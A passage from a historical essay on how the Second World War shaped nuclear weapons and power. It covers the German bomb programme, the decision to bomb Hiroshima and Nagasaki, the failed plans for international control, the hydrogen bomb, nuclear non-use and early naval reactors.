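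The war thus helped one of these programmes and held back the others. It brought vast sums to the programme in the United States, the only country with a huge economy and no enemy bombing or invading its mainland. Other governments needed their physicists and metal for weapons that would be ready sooner. This weakens the simple version of the tendency reading, in which conflict produces dangerous technologies wherever it occurs. A defender of that reading can answer that one success is enough because other countries can copy it, as the Soviet Union did.

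### What Germany was doing

Germany started early but never moved beyond research. Popp and colleagues argue that its physicists lacked a sound calculation of how a bomb would work, which was what had got the British started. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, gave bombs half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and the bomb he described was really a reactor running out of control. German scientists knew from an American paper of June 1940 that a reactor would produce plutonium. In February 1942 the Army Ordnance Office praised plutonium as an explosive at the start and end of a long review, but the technical chapters in between, based on 140 secret reports, contained no work on it.

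In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German government ordered an end to research that would not help in the current war, and the army handed the uranium project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, became convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, some 200 times the uranium budget.

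Germany spent about $800 million on the V-2, at 2.5 marks to the dollar. That was less than half of what the Americans spent on the bomb, contrary to Ord's claim that Germany spent more. But the German economy was also less than half the size of the American one, so Popp and colleagues treat the two burdens as about equal. Germany could afford only one project on that scale, and it chose a rocket that carried conventional explosives.

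Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb, because Germany could not have built the separation plants or protected them from air raids. They think a few plutonium bombs were barely conceivable by 1944 if a determined programme had begun in mid-1940, when Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for one. According to recent work, German scientists' measurement of graphite was correct for German graphite, which contained more impurities than the American kind. Popp and colleagues also reject the common story, repeated by Ord, that the scientists got this measurement wrong.

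The historian Mark Walker, who has written the standard accounts of the programme, takes a kinder view of the scientists' efforts. He thinks that whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. The state made no industrial effort, but in his view the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, pointing out that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the men who would have had to build the bomb. This is good evidence that those men had time for other things, but it doesn't show what they would have done if ordered to build one.

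### When the Allies found out

In June 1942, the month of Speer's choice, Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton was assuming, without any intelligence from Germany, that its scientists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. The warning also helped his case for more money. He was close to right about reactors. Around May, Heisenberg's experiment in Leipzig produced more neutrons than it absorbed, slightly before Enrico Fermi's did in Chicago.

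Evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb came in gradually. Peierls read the German journals during the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". By the end of 1943, British intelligence thought the German project was making no progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the country was "probably in a race". By June he was telling them about the race in the past tense. In November, American scientists following the troops into Europe found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Groves seems to have been fully satisfied only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists and their uranium.

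This helps explain why historians give such different dates for the end of the fear. More than half of the $1.83 billion was spent in 1944 and 1945, after British intelligence had stopped believing in a German bomb. Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the German programme for most of the war, since fear of it had started their own and they went to great trouble to sabotage its heavy water.

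### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He left in December 1944, and later wrote that once the Germans had abandoned their project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He seems to have been the only scientist to resign for that reason. He was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Belfield cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as saying that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told them.

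Rotblat attributed his colleagues' persistence partly to curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, explained his own persistence similarly. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that he told the BBC he forgot, in the rush, to think about why he had joined.

Officials had reason to fear for their careers if the project failed. Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that if it succeeded Congress would not investigate it, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Later that month Groves and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". There was also a military reason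 to continue, since Japan was still fighting.

Belfield concludes from this that some of the cleverest and best-intentioned people of their generation believed in a race that was not happening, and that the main effect of their work was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. Without the war, he argues, it would have been difficult to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on them. His second example of a mistaken belief in a race is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles but in 1961 found four.

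One reader replied that this was hindsight, because nobody in 1940 or 1942 could rule out a German bomb, and the possibility that Hitler alone would have nuclear weapons was bad enough to justify guarding against it. Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew at the time, and he found it more interesting that better information in 1944 did not stop the project. Another reader objected that he had chosen two cases that fitted his warning and passed quickly over the opposite mistake, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. Belfield answered that he meant his cases as a caution and did not claim that false alarms were the norm.

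Both sides can be right, because the insurance argument is strong for 1940 to 1942 and gets weaker with each report from Germany. Ord also thinks racing was reasonable, but notes that it slightly raised the risk it was meant to reduce, because signs of American work gave the German programme a little encouragement. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

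Belfield's estimate of a decade is probably too long because it assumes that a bomb needed a wartime budget. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union developed centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the other methods. A peacetime programme could have been slower and much cheaper.

### From a harbour to a city

Most of the scientists assumed they were building a weapon to use on Germany, or to stop Germany from using one. But as early as 5 May 1943, the general view on the committee supervising Groves was that the best first target would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo. The others preferred a target in deep water in case the bomb failed to explode, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud. In 1995, Hans Bethe, who had been head of theory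 at Los Alamos during the war, was amazed when Makhijani told him about this meeting.

Most of the evidence on early targeting, which Makhijani calls fragmentary, suggests that the planners preferred Japan to Germany as a target. In late 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, an aircraft the Americans never intended to use in Europe. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration", and the summary of their meeting does not mention Germany. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a counter-threat to an enemy with the same weapon. The planners suspected Germany of working on one, but they moved towards using the bomb on Japan, which the project's scientists knew lacked the resources to build its own.

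The proposed target changed from a fleet in 1943 to a city in 1945. Between those dates, the Allies became used to destroying cities from the air. British and American bombers killed about 25,000 people in Dresden in February 1945. In March, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people in a single raid. Conventional bombing killed some 400,000 Japanese civilians during the war, according to Ord. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60 per cent as many.

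In 1940, Frisch and Peierls thought the likely civilian deaths might stop Britain from using an atomic bomb at all. By the summer of 1945, the number of civilians it would kill no longer set it apart from other bombing, and Byrnes, by then an adviser to President Truman, proposed dropping it on "a war plant surrounded by workers' homes". Of everything the war contributed to the bomb's use, this acceptance of civilian deaths is the hardest to imagine in peacetime.

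### The scientists who objected

Most of the organised dissent came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished their hardest work by 1944 and had time to think about the post-war world. On 11 June 1945 seven of them, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, signed a report by a committee chaired by James Franck, a refugee physicist from Germany. The Franck Report opposed an unannounced attack on Japan, arguing that the United States would lose the world's goodwill, start an arms race and make an agreement to control the weapon less likely. It proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place.

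The Franck Report came too late. On 1 June, the Interim Committee that Stimson had formed to advise on atomic energy had already backed Byrnes's proposal to use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Byers notes that historians believe Truman made up his mind after meeting Byrnes later that day. The committee's scientific panel (Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence) answered the report within a few days, saying it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

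Ord believes the panel looked seriously for a harmless demonstration and gave up reluctantly. Byers is more suspicious, because Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson with a covering note that seemed designed to weaken its effect. Her reading of the note is plausible, but a demonstration would have been more complicated than an ordinary attack, and it might not have impressed the Japanese government.

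In 1944 Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in person to propose telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and Churchill rejected the plan. Szilard also tried to reach the president directly. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt on the long-term dangers, and Einstein wrote to ask the president to see him. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then got an appointment with Byrnes, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full surrender terms and refused them. According to Ord, the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and Truman never saw it. Groves later dismissed many of the signers.

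The scientists' main power had been that they could refuse to build the weapon, but by the summer of 1945 they had almost finished it. Secrecy kept them from appealing to Congress or the public, and the Army ordered the younger Chicago scientists to hold discussions in twos and threes. The scientists were also divided. Teller thought that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and so make a later nuclear war less likely. By Rotblat's account, most of his colleagues were content to let others decide.

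### Whether the bombings were misuse

Those who defend the harm as unavoidable argue mainly that the alternative was worse. The Allies planned to invade Japan on 1 November, and many estimates of the deaths on each side were far higher than the number the bombs killed. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, nine days after Hiroshima. Even then, officers attempted a coup to keep the war going, which suggests that Japan was not about to give up easily. Ord criticises much about the decision but accepts that the comparison with an invasion made sense within its limits.

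Critics answer that the United States had options besides the bombs and an invasion. The landing was still twelve weeks away when the Americans bombed Hiroshima, and some American commanders thought a blockade and conventional bombing would be enough. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Japanese diplomats were already looking for a way to end the war, and the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender hindered them. Ord thinks the demand was militarily unnecessary. The final Allied warning to Japan, the Potsdam Declaration of July, did not mention a new kind of weapon.

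The Survey's conclusion weakens the defence less than it appears to, because it was written with hindsight and because months of blockade and fire raids could also have killed a great many people. Critics need to identify an alternative that would have ended the war with fewer deaths. The best candidate is an explicit warning combined with clearer surrender terms. The Americans could have tried this in July with little military disadvantage, and still used the bomb in August if it failed. Nobody knows whether Japan would have accepted, but because the Americans did not try, it is difficult to argue that all of the harm was unavoidable.

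The bombing of Nagasaki is harder to justify than the bombing of Hiroshima. It came only three days later, which gave the Japanese government very little time to take in what had happened. Soviet troops invaded Manchuria the same day, so historians cannot cleanly separate the second bomb's effect on Japan's decision to surrender from the effect of the invasion.

Some historians think the bombing was really meant to impress the Soviet Union, and Byers leans towards this view. Byrnes's remark to Szilard is evidence that at least one influential adviser thought that way. But a bad motive would not settle whether the harm was avoidable, because a bombing meant to frighten Moscow could still have shortened the war.

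### Whether anyone decided

Some historians doubt that there was much of a decision to use the bomb. They argue that a government that had spent so much money and scarce material on a decisive weapon was always going to use it in the war. When the Under Secretary of War asked Groves in March 1945 whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb, Groves said he had heard no such rumours, and added that flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorised the work.

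Some evidence suggests that the bomb's use was not inevitable. Roosevelt and Churchill had left the question open in 1944, the Interim Committee asked its scientists about a demonstration, and Truman could have said no. Belfield considers it unclear how far Truman approved the attack on Hiroshima in advance with full knowledge of what it would do. Officials plainly made choices about the target, the warning and the date, but it is much harder to find a meeting at which someone with authority proposed leaving a finished bomb unused.

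The evidence favours the view that use was the default, at least for the bombing of Hiroshima. On this view, the conditions in which the bomb emerged explain the bombing very well, and a different president would probably have done the same. The alternative is that Truman made a real choice, and the conditions made it easy to use the bomb but did not force him to.

Yet the bomb was barely ready in time. The first test came thirty days before Japan surrendered. If the Strategic Bombing Survey was right, the war would probably have ended without the bomb being used had it been delayed by about three and a half months. Ord says that Briggs kept the MAUD report from American scientists for five months, and he might have kept it longer without Oliphant's visit.

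## 1944 to the 1960s: international control, the hydrogen bomb and non-use

The war largely explains why the United States bombed Hiroshima. It may not explain the next twenty years, when the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and used none of them in war. If the wartime start had fixed the technology's course, attempts to change it should have failed for reasons that date from the war. The first attempt began before Los Alamos had finished the bomb.

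### Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser at Los Alamos. He expected an arms race after the war. When he met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, he asked them to tell Stalin about the project and start discussing control before anyone used the weapon. He warned in a memorandum for Roosevelt, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum, that without an agreement a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

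Bohr's argument depended on timing. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Atomic Archive), he recalled hoping that early talks between the wartime allies would create the trust they needed to co-operate on other matters. The same offer of talks would be hard to tell from a threat once the bomb had destroyed a city. But Bohr had no scheme to present to a president. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note that he said nothing specific about inspection, raw materials or what would happen to existing plants.

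Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression. But in their agreement that September about using the bomb on Japan, Roosevelt and Churchill began by rejecting the idea of telling the world about the project, and they also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

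Soviet spies had been reporting on the atomic bomb project for at least two years, so telling Stalin about it would have given away very little. Roosevelt and Churchill refused to make this gesture, and nobody knows whether Stalin would have responded to it.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Proposals to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, known as international control, became popular after Hiroshima. By late 1945 James Byrnes, now Secretary of State, had found that the bomb did not make the Russians more manageable after all, and he took up Vannevar Bush's plan to share information and open plants to inspection in stages. In December the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council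 on security matters because they had a veto there.

Byrnes then asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy. Acheson's committee handed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity authority. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist and supplied most of the ideas. The group finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March.

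The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A country allowed to mine uranium and run any reactor it liked could get most of the way to a bomb while obeying the rules, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. So they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*), and run the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would then know it was illegal, whatever its purpose.

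Countries could still run power reactors on fuel from the authority. The consultants hoped to make this fuel useless for bombs by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in another isotope of the same element. They admitted that a skilled country could undo this with enough effort. Other scientists and Leslie Groves attacked the idea soon after the report became public, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported it. The problems with denaturing were a serious weakness because the plan depended on separating safe uses of nuclear technology from dangerous ones.

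The consultants also planned for the agreement's possible collapse. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if governments seized whatever was on their soil, none of them would have a big lead. The United States would keep its own plants running until the authority existed, and would hand over its bombs last. The report gave no date for handing them over, and did not say whether the authority should destroy them or keep them. It also did not mention penalties, because the consultants did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

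### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that anyone who broke the agreement must face swift and certain punishment, which no country should be able to veto.

The Department of Energy treats this as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe list others, including a larger role for private companies and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. They call the survey a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw after giving up very little.

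Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order, so that countries would ban the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. On Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, the three schemes compare as follows.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | All uranium and thorium, and all dangerous plants | Dangerous activities only; inspection or licences for the rest | None |
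| Early steps | Exchange of information in stages | Survey of resources, including Soviet ones | A treaty banning the weapons |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end, with no date | Given up in stages, as controls took effect | Destroyed within three months |
| Penalties | Not mentioned | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Veto | Not mentioned | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

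Neither side moved much in the next six months. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection under the Security Council, after his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were criticising the lack of any mention of control in the Soviet position. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on the two men's cables, warns against concluding that Stalin wanted an agreement, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. On 31 December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

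### Why control failed

Some of the obstacles to international control came directly from the war. The largest was that the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any order of steps would favour one of them. *The Manhattan Project* summarises the Soviet complaint that the talks could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce other countries. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made a similar point. He argued that American ignorance of Soviet research and uranium gave the Soviet Union two bargaining advantages, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before he decided whether to continue negotiating.

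Wartime secrecy also continued after the war, and Groves still controlled most of the information. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not mention to the people he was advising. Bush and James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. Truman believed Groves, so he felt little urgency. He also did not know how many bombs he had. In January 1946, military planners assumed that 196 would be available, but at the end of that year there were about seven.

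Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project was also a product of the war. When news of a spy ring reached the American press in February 1946, public support for sharing anything fell, and rumours of a congressional investigation frightened some of the scientists who had been campaigning for control.

Other obstacles would have existed without the war. Stalin would not accept foreign inspectors travelling around his country, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. These obstacles came from sovereignty and the closed Soviet system, and they would have been just as hard to overcome if scientists had developed the bomb slowly in peacetime.

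American domestic politics also hurt the chances of international control. Truman picked Baruch largely to satisfy Congress and conservatives, and soon regretted it. The scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home, which left them less time for the international plan. Public opinion was confused. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. Baruch then staked his reputation on ending the Security Council veto over punishing violators. The veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war with it whatever the Council's rules said.

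Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan and can imagine success only if something large had been different, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two countries having equal forces. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Forty years later, Gromyko believed that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and had known that Truman would not give up his.

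The war therefore added obstacles to a plan that probably would have failed anyway, but it also helped to create the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that governments took such radical plans seriously because people had just lived through a catastrophe and wanted new institutions. If the bomb had been developed in peacetime, there might have been less secrecy and a more even balance of power, but also much less willingness to hand uranium mines to the United Nations. Some quarrels came only partly from the war. The Soviet Union and the United States had incompatible political systems before 1939, but they were arguing about Poland and Germany because of where their armies had stopped in 1945.

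In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Asterisk puts the number today at nine. It attributes this mainly to governments deciding that the bomb was not worth having, and partly to security guarantees, export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had weapons. When the Cold War ended, the two largest arsenals together held about 57,000 weapons.

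### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb comes closest in this history to a nuclear weapon that a government chose to develop in peacetime. It uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which releases more energy. Larger fission bombs are harder to build because their material has to stay below critical mass until firing. Hydrogen fuel has no critical mass, so designers can keep adding it. Edward Teller had been promoting the idea since 1942.

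In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb. American intelligence had recently named mid-1953 as the most likely date. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and others called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from Groves, asked its scientific advisers whether to start one. Oppenheimer chaired the group, which included Conant, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi.

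The eight advisers who met at the end of October all opposed a crash programme. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but objected that its only real use would be to destroy very large cities, and that bigger fission bombs could already meet any military need. Six of them wrote that nobody should ever build it, and that the United States could set "some limitations on the totality of war" by holding back. Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but would have made American restraint depend on what other countries did. They suggested asking those countries to promise not to develop it. The need for inspectors on Soviet soil had helped to sink the Baruch Plan, but this promise would not require them, because nobody could be sure of such a weapon without testing it, and other countries could detect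 the test. Truman's government never tried the idea.

Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisers, but the military chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950, almost five months before the Korean War began, Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. By one well-known account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said there was no choice.

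In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He later called the design "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The first full test, in the Pacific in November 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

The Franck Report objected in 1945, when the fission bomb was almost finished, and had little chance of being heard. In 1949 the objectors to the hydrogen bomb were the government's own chief advisers, they spoke before there was a workable design, and the president knew what they thought. They had time to object because the country was at peace, but they still failed to prevent the weapon.

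Historians have argued about whether restraint would have worked. Herbert York, who ran one of the two American weapons laboratories in the 1950s, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the risk of restraint was small, because the American stock of fission bombs would have protected the country while it caught up with any Soviet lead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building it. Both can be right, because York's argument does not depend on Soviet restraint. Truman's fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was better founded than the earlier fear of a German atomic bomb, because Soviet physicists had been studying the weapon since the late 1940s.

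The comparison with the fission bomb is imperfect. The United States was not fighting anyone when it decided to build the hydrogen bomb, but 1949 and 1950 were not otherwise peaceful. The hydrogen bomb also depended on wartime work, because it needed a fission bomb to set it off and its designers worked at a laboratory created for the war. The Korean War then broke out five months after the decision and eased budget limits for most of the development. The hydrogen bomb is therefore good evidence that a government will build such a weapon without a war to use it in, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without the Second World War.

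No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but tests of the bomb have harmed people. An American test in March 1954 was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Nobody had to explode a weapon of that size there, so the test fits the definition of misuse better than many wartime cases do.

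### Truman's order and the years of monopoly

When Baruch presented his plan in June 1946, he said that the terror of weapons "has never stopped man from employing them" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). So far this has not proved true of nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war in the more than eighty years since.

The change began within days of Hiroshima. The bombing order of July 1945 had told commanders to drop further bombs as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki required no new decision from Truman. On 10 August, with another bomb expected in about a week, he ordered commanders not to drop it without his permission. According to Wallace's diary, he told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that day on one condition, which made stopping easier. But the war was still going on, and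 the same president had changed the default from use to non-use under the same conditions.

For the next four years the United States could have used the bomb without fear of nuclear retaliation. Several American generals wanted to destroy the Soviet programme while they could, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe give mostly practical reasons why the United States did not attack. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and did not know where the Soviet plants were. The Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response, and the public was tired of war. American officials also thought they had plenty of time, so Groves's bad estimate may have helped prevent a war.

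### Korea

The Korean War, from 1950 to 1953, is the best test of whether war alone leads to nuclear use. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five. That November, Chinese troops inflicted one of the worst defeats in the history of the American army. Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. In April 1951 Truman sent bombs across the Pacific. Eisenhower, who succeeded him in 1953, discussed using them more than once, but neither president used them.

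The Americans had several reasons not to use the bomb in Korea. Conventional bombing had already hit most of the targets there. Planners wanted to save their bombs in case the Soviet Union attacked Europe, the allies were strongly opposed, and a nuclear attack on China might have brought the Soviet Union into the war. If the bomb had been used and had failed to stop the Chinese, people would also have feared it less afterwards. In 1945 nearly all of these considerations had favored using it. Japan was isolated, no other country had the weapon, and the Americans expected it to end the war. The bomb was therefore likely to be used in the Second World War because of the kind of war it was and how close it was to ending.

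### Deterrence and the taboo

The usual explanation for non-use is deterrence, meaning that a country does not attack because it expects nuclear retaliation. This is persuasive for the Americans and the Soviets from the mid-1950s onwards, when each could do enormous damage to the other. It is less persuasive for the years of the American monopoly, and it explains little about wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without either using nuclear weapons.

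The political scientist Nina Tannenwald offers another explanation in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She argues that people came to see nuclear weapons of any size as a separate and unacceptable kind of weapon, and that leaders either shared this view or expected to suffer consequences for violating it. In her account, anti-nuclear movements and countries without the bomb did much to establish the taboo, sometimes against American resistance. In 1953 Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained about a "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons and wanted to break it down, which suggests that the distinction was constraining him.

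Critics think she overstates the inhibition. T. V. Paul prefers to call it a tradition, which governments keep because breaking it would hurt their reputation and encourage others to use the bomb. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in a survey experiment about a war with Iran, and a clear majority approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. That finding is strong evidence against a taboo among the public, but weaker evidence about presidents, who have more to lose and have to deal with allies.

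The Korean War cannot settle the dispute, because practical and moral reasons both favored not using nuclear weapons. Vietnam is better evidence for Tannenwald, since the United States had thousands of weapons by then, including small ones for battlefield use. But officials also worried about how China and the Soviet Union would react. Deterrence was probably the main reason the superpowers did not use nuclear weapons against each other, and the taboo mattered most where nobody could retaliate.

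### Near misses

Non-use also depended on luck. In October 1960 an American radar station in Greenland reported a large missile attack after picking up the rising moon. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single switch kept one of them from exploding after other safety devices had failed. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

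Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. He had no way to calculate this, but even at the lower figure, the chance of getting through three such crises without war would be only about 30 per cent. The risk could have been fairly high throughout the period since 1945 even though there have been no nuclear attacks, and nuclear weapons can also go off without anyone intending to use them.

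### War, rivalry and premise 3

Premise 3 is too broad in holding that nuclear technology was unlikely to be used well because it emerged in wartime. The war made the attacks of August 1945 much more likely, but the United States had hundreds of bombs during the Korean War and did not use them. The arms race did not depend on war either. The Soviet test of 1949 led to the American hydrogen bomb programme in peacetime, much as fear of a rival had driven the two earlier fission programmes.

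The war may even have made later use of nuclear weapons less likely. Asterisk traces the taboo to the details of what happened to people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, roughly the effect Teller hoped for in 1945. That does not justify the attacks, and nobody can know whether a test in front of witnesses would have had the same effect. But if a slower peacetime programme had produced the first bombs around 1950, the generals in Korea would have had a new weapon that no one had seen used on a city, and the president would have had less reason to forbid its use.

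## 1946 to the 1970s: whether a military start harmed nuclear power

Bad conditions can also spoil a technology's good uses. Electricity is the obvious test for nuclear technology, because reactors can generate a lot of it without smoke or carbon dioxide. In his Slow Boring article imagining a Germany without Hitler, Matthew Yglesias argues that the bomb programme sped up nuclear science but probably held back nuclear electricity in the long run. He thinks this may be the Manhattan Project's most important legacy.

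In his peacetime history, research reactors lead to power stations, which state governments at first regulate like other utilities. Later the Environmental Protection Agency takes over and applies one safety standard to every kind of power plant. Coal loses its price advantage under that standard, so nuclear power slowly replaces it. Reactors arrive later than they really did, but countries build more of them.

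Yglesias puts American GDP in 1940 at $200 billion and Los Alamos's share of the bomb project's money at 10 per cent. The correct figures are about $100 billion and roughly 4 per cent. These errors don't affect his case about electricity, which depends on whether the military start favoured the wrong reactor, put nuclear power under the wrong regulator and taught the public to associate power stations with bombs.

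### From a submarine to Shippingport

Diesel engines need air and fission doesn't, so a nuclear submarine can stay under water for months, but its reactor has to fit inside the hull. The wartime reactors used graphite to slow their neutrons. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor can be much smaller. According to *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020), Alvin Weinberg's team at Oak Ridge, the wartime laboratory in Tennessee, suggested water for submarines for this reason and because naval engineers already knew how to handle it.

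In a pressurised water reactor, water slows the neutrons and carries away the heat. The hot water, which high pressure keeps from boiling, heats a separate water circuit that makes steam for a turbine. Ordinary water, or light water, also absorbs some neutrons, so the reactor needs uranium with extra uranium-235. The United States could make this fuel in the separation plants it had built for the bomb. Britain and France had no such plants at first, as Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor* points out, and they began with graphite reactors that ran on natural uranium.

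Two early episodes are good evidence that military work on reactors displaced civilian work. In April 1946, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1970), the Manhattan Project invited companies and the Navy to send engineers to Oak Ridge to help design the world's first power reactor. Captain Hyman Rickover led the naval group, and the Navy learned about reactors from this civilian project. The Atomic Energy Commission soon abandoned the gas-cooled power reactor, and many of its engineers moved to the Navy's submarine project. In 1950, General Electric was working on a sodium-cooled reactor that was supposed to become the first economic civilian plant. The Commission turned it into a second submarine project, partly because the design was proving difficult and partly because relations with the Soviet Union had worsened.

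Rickover's pressurised water prototype in Idaho first sustained a chain reaction in March 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* put to sea in January 1955. By then he also had a civilian power station to build. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), written by two historians at the Commission who had full access to its files, describes how he got that job.

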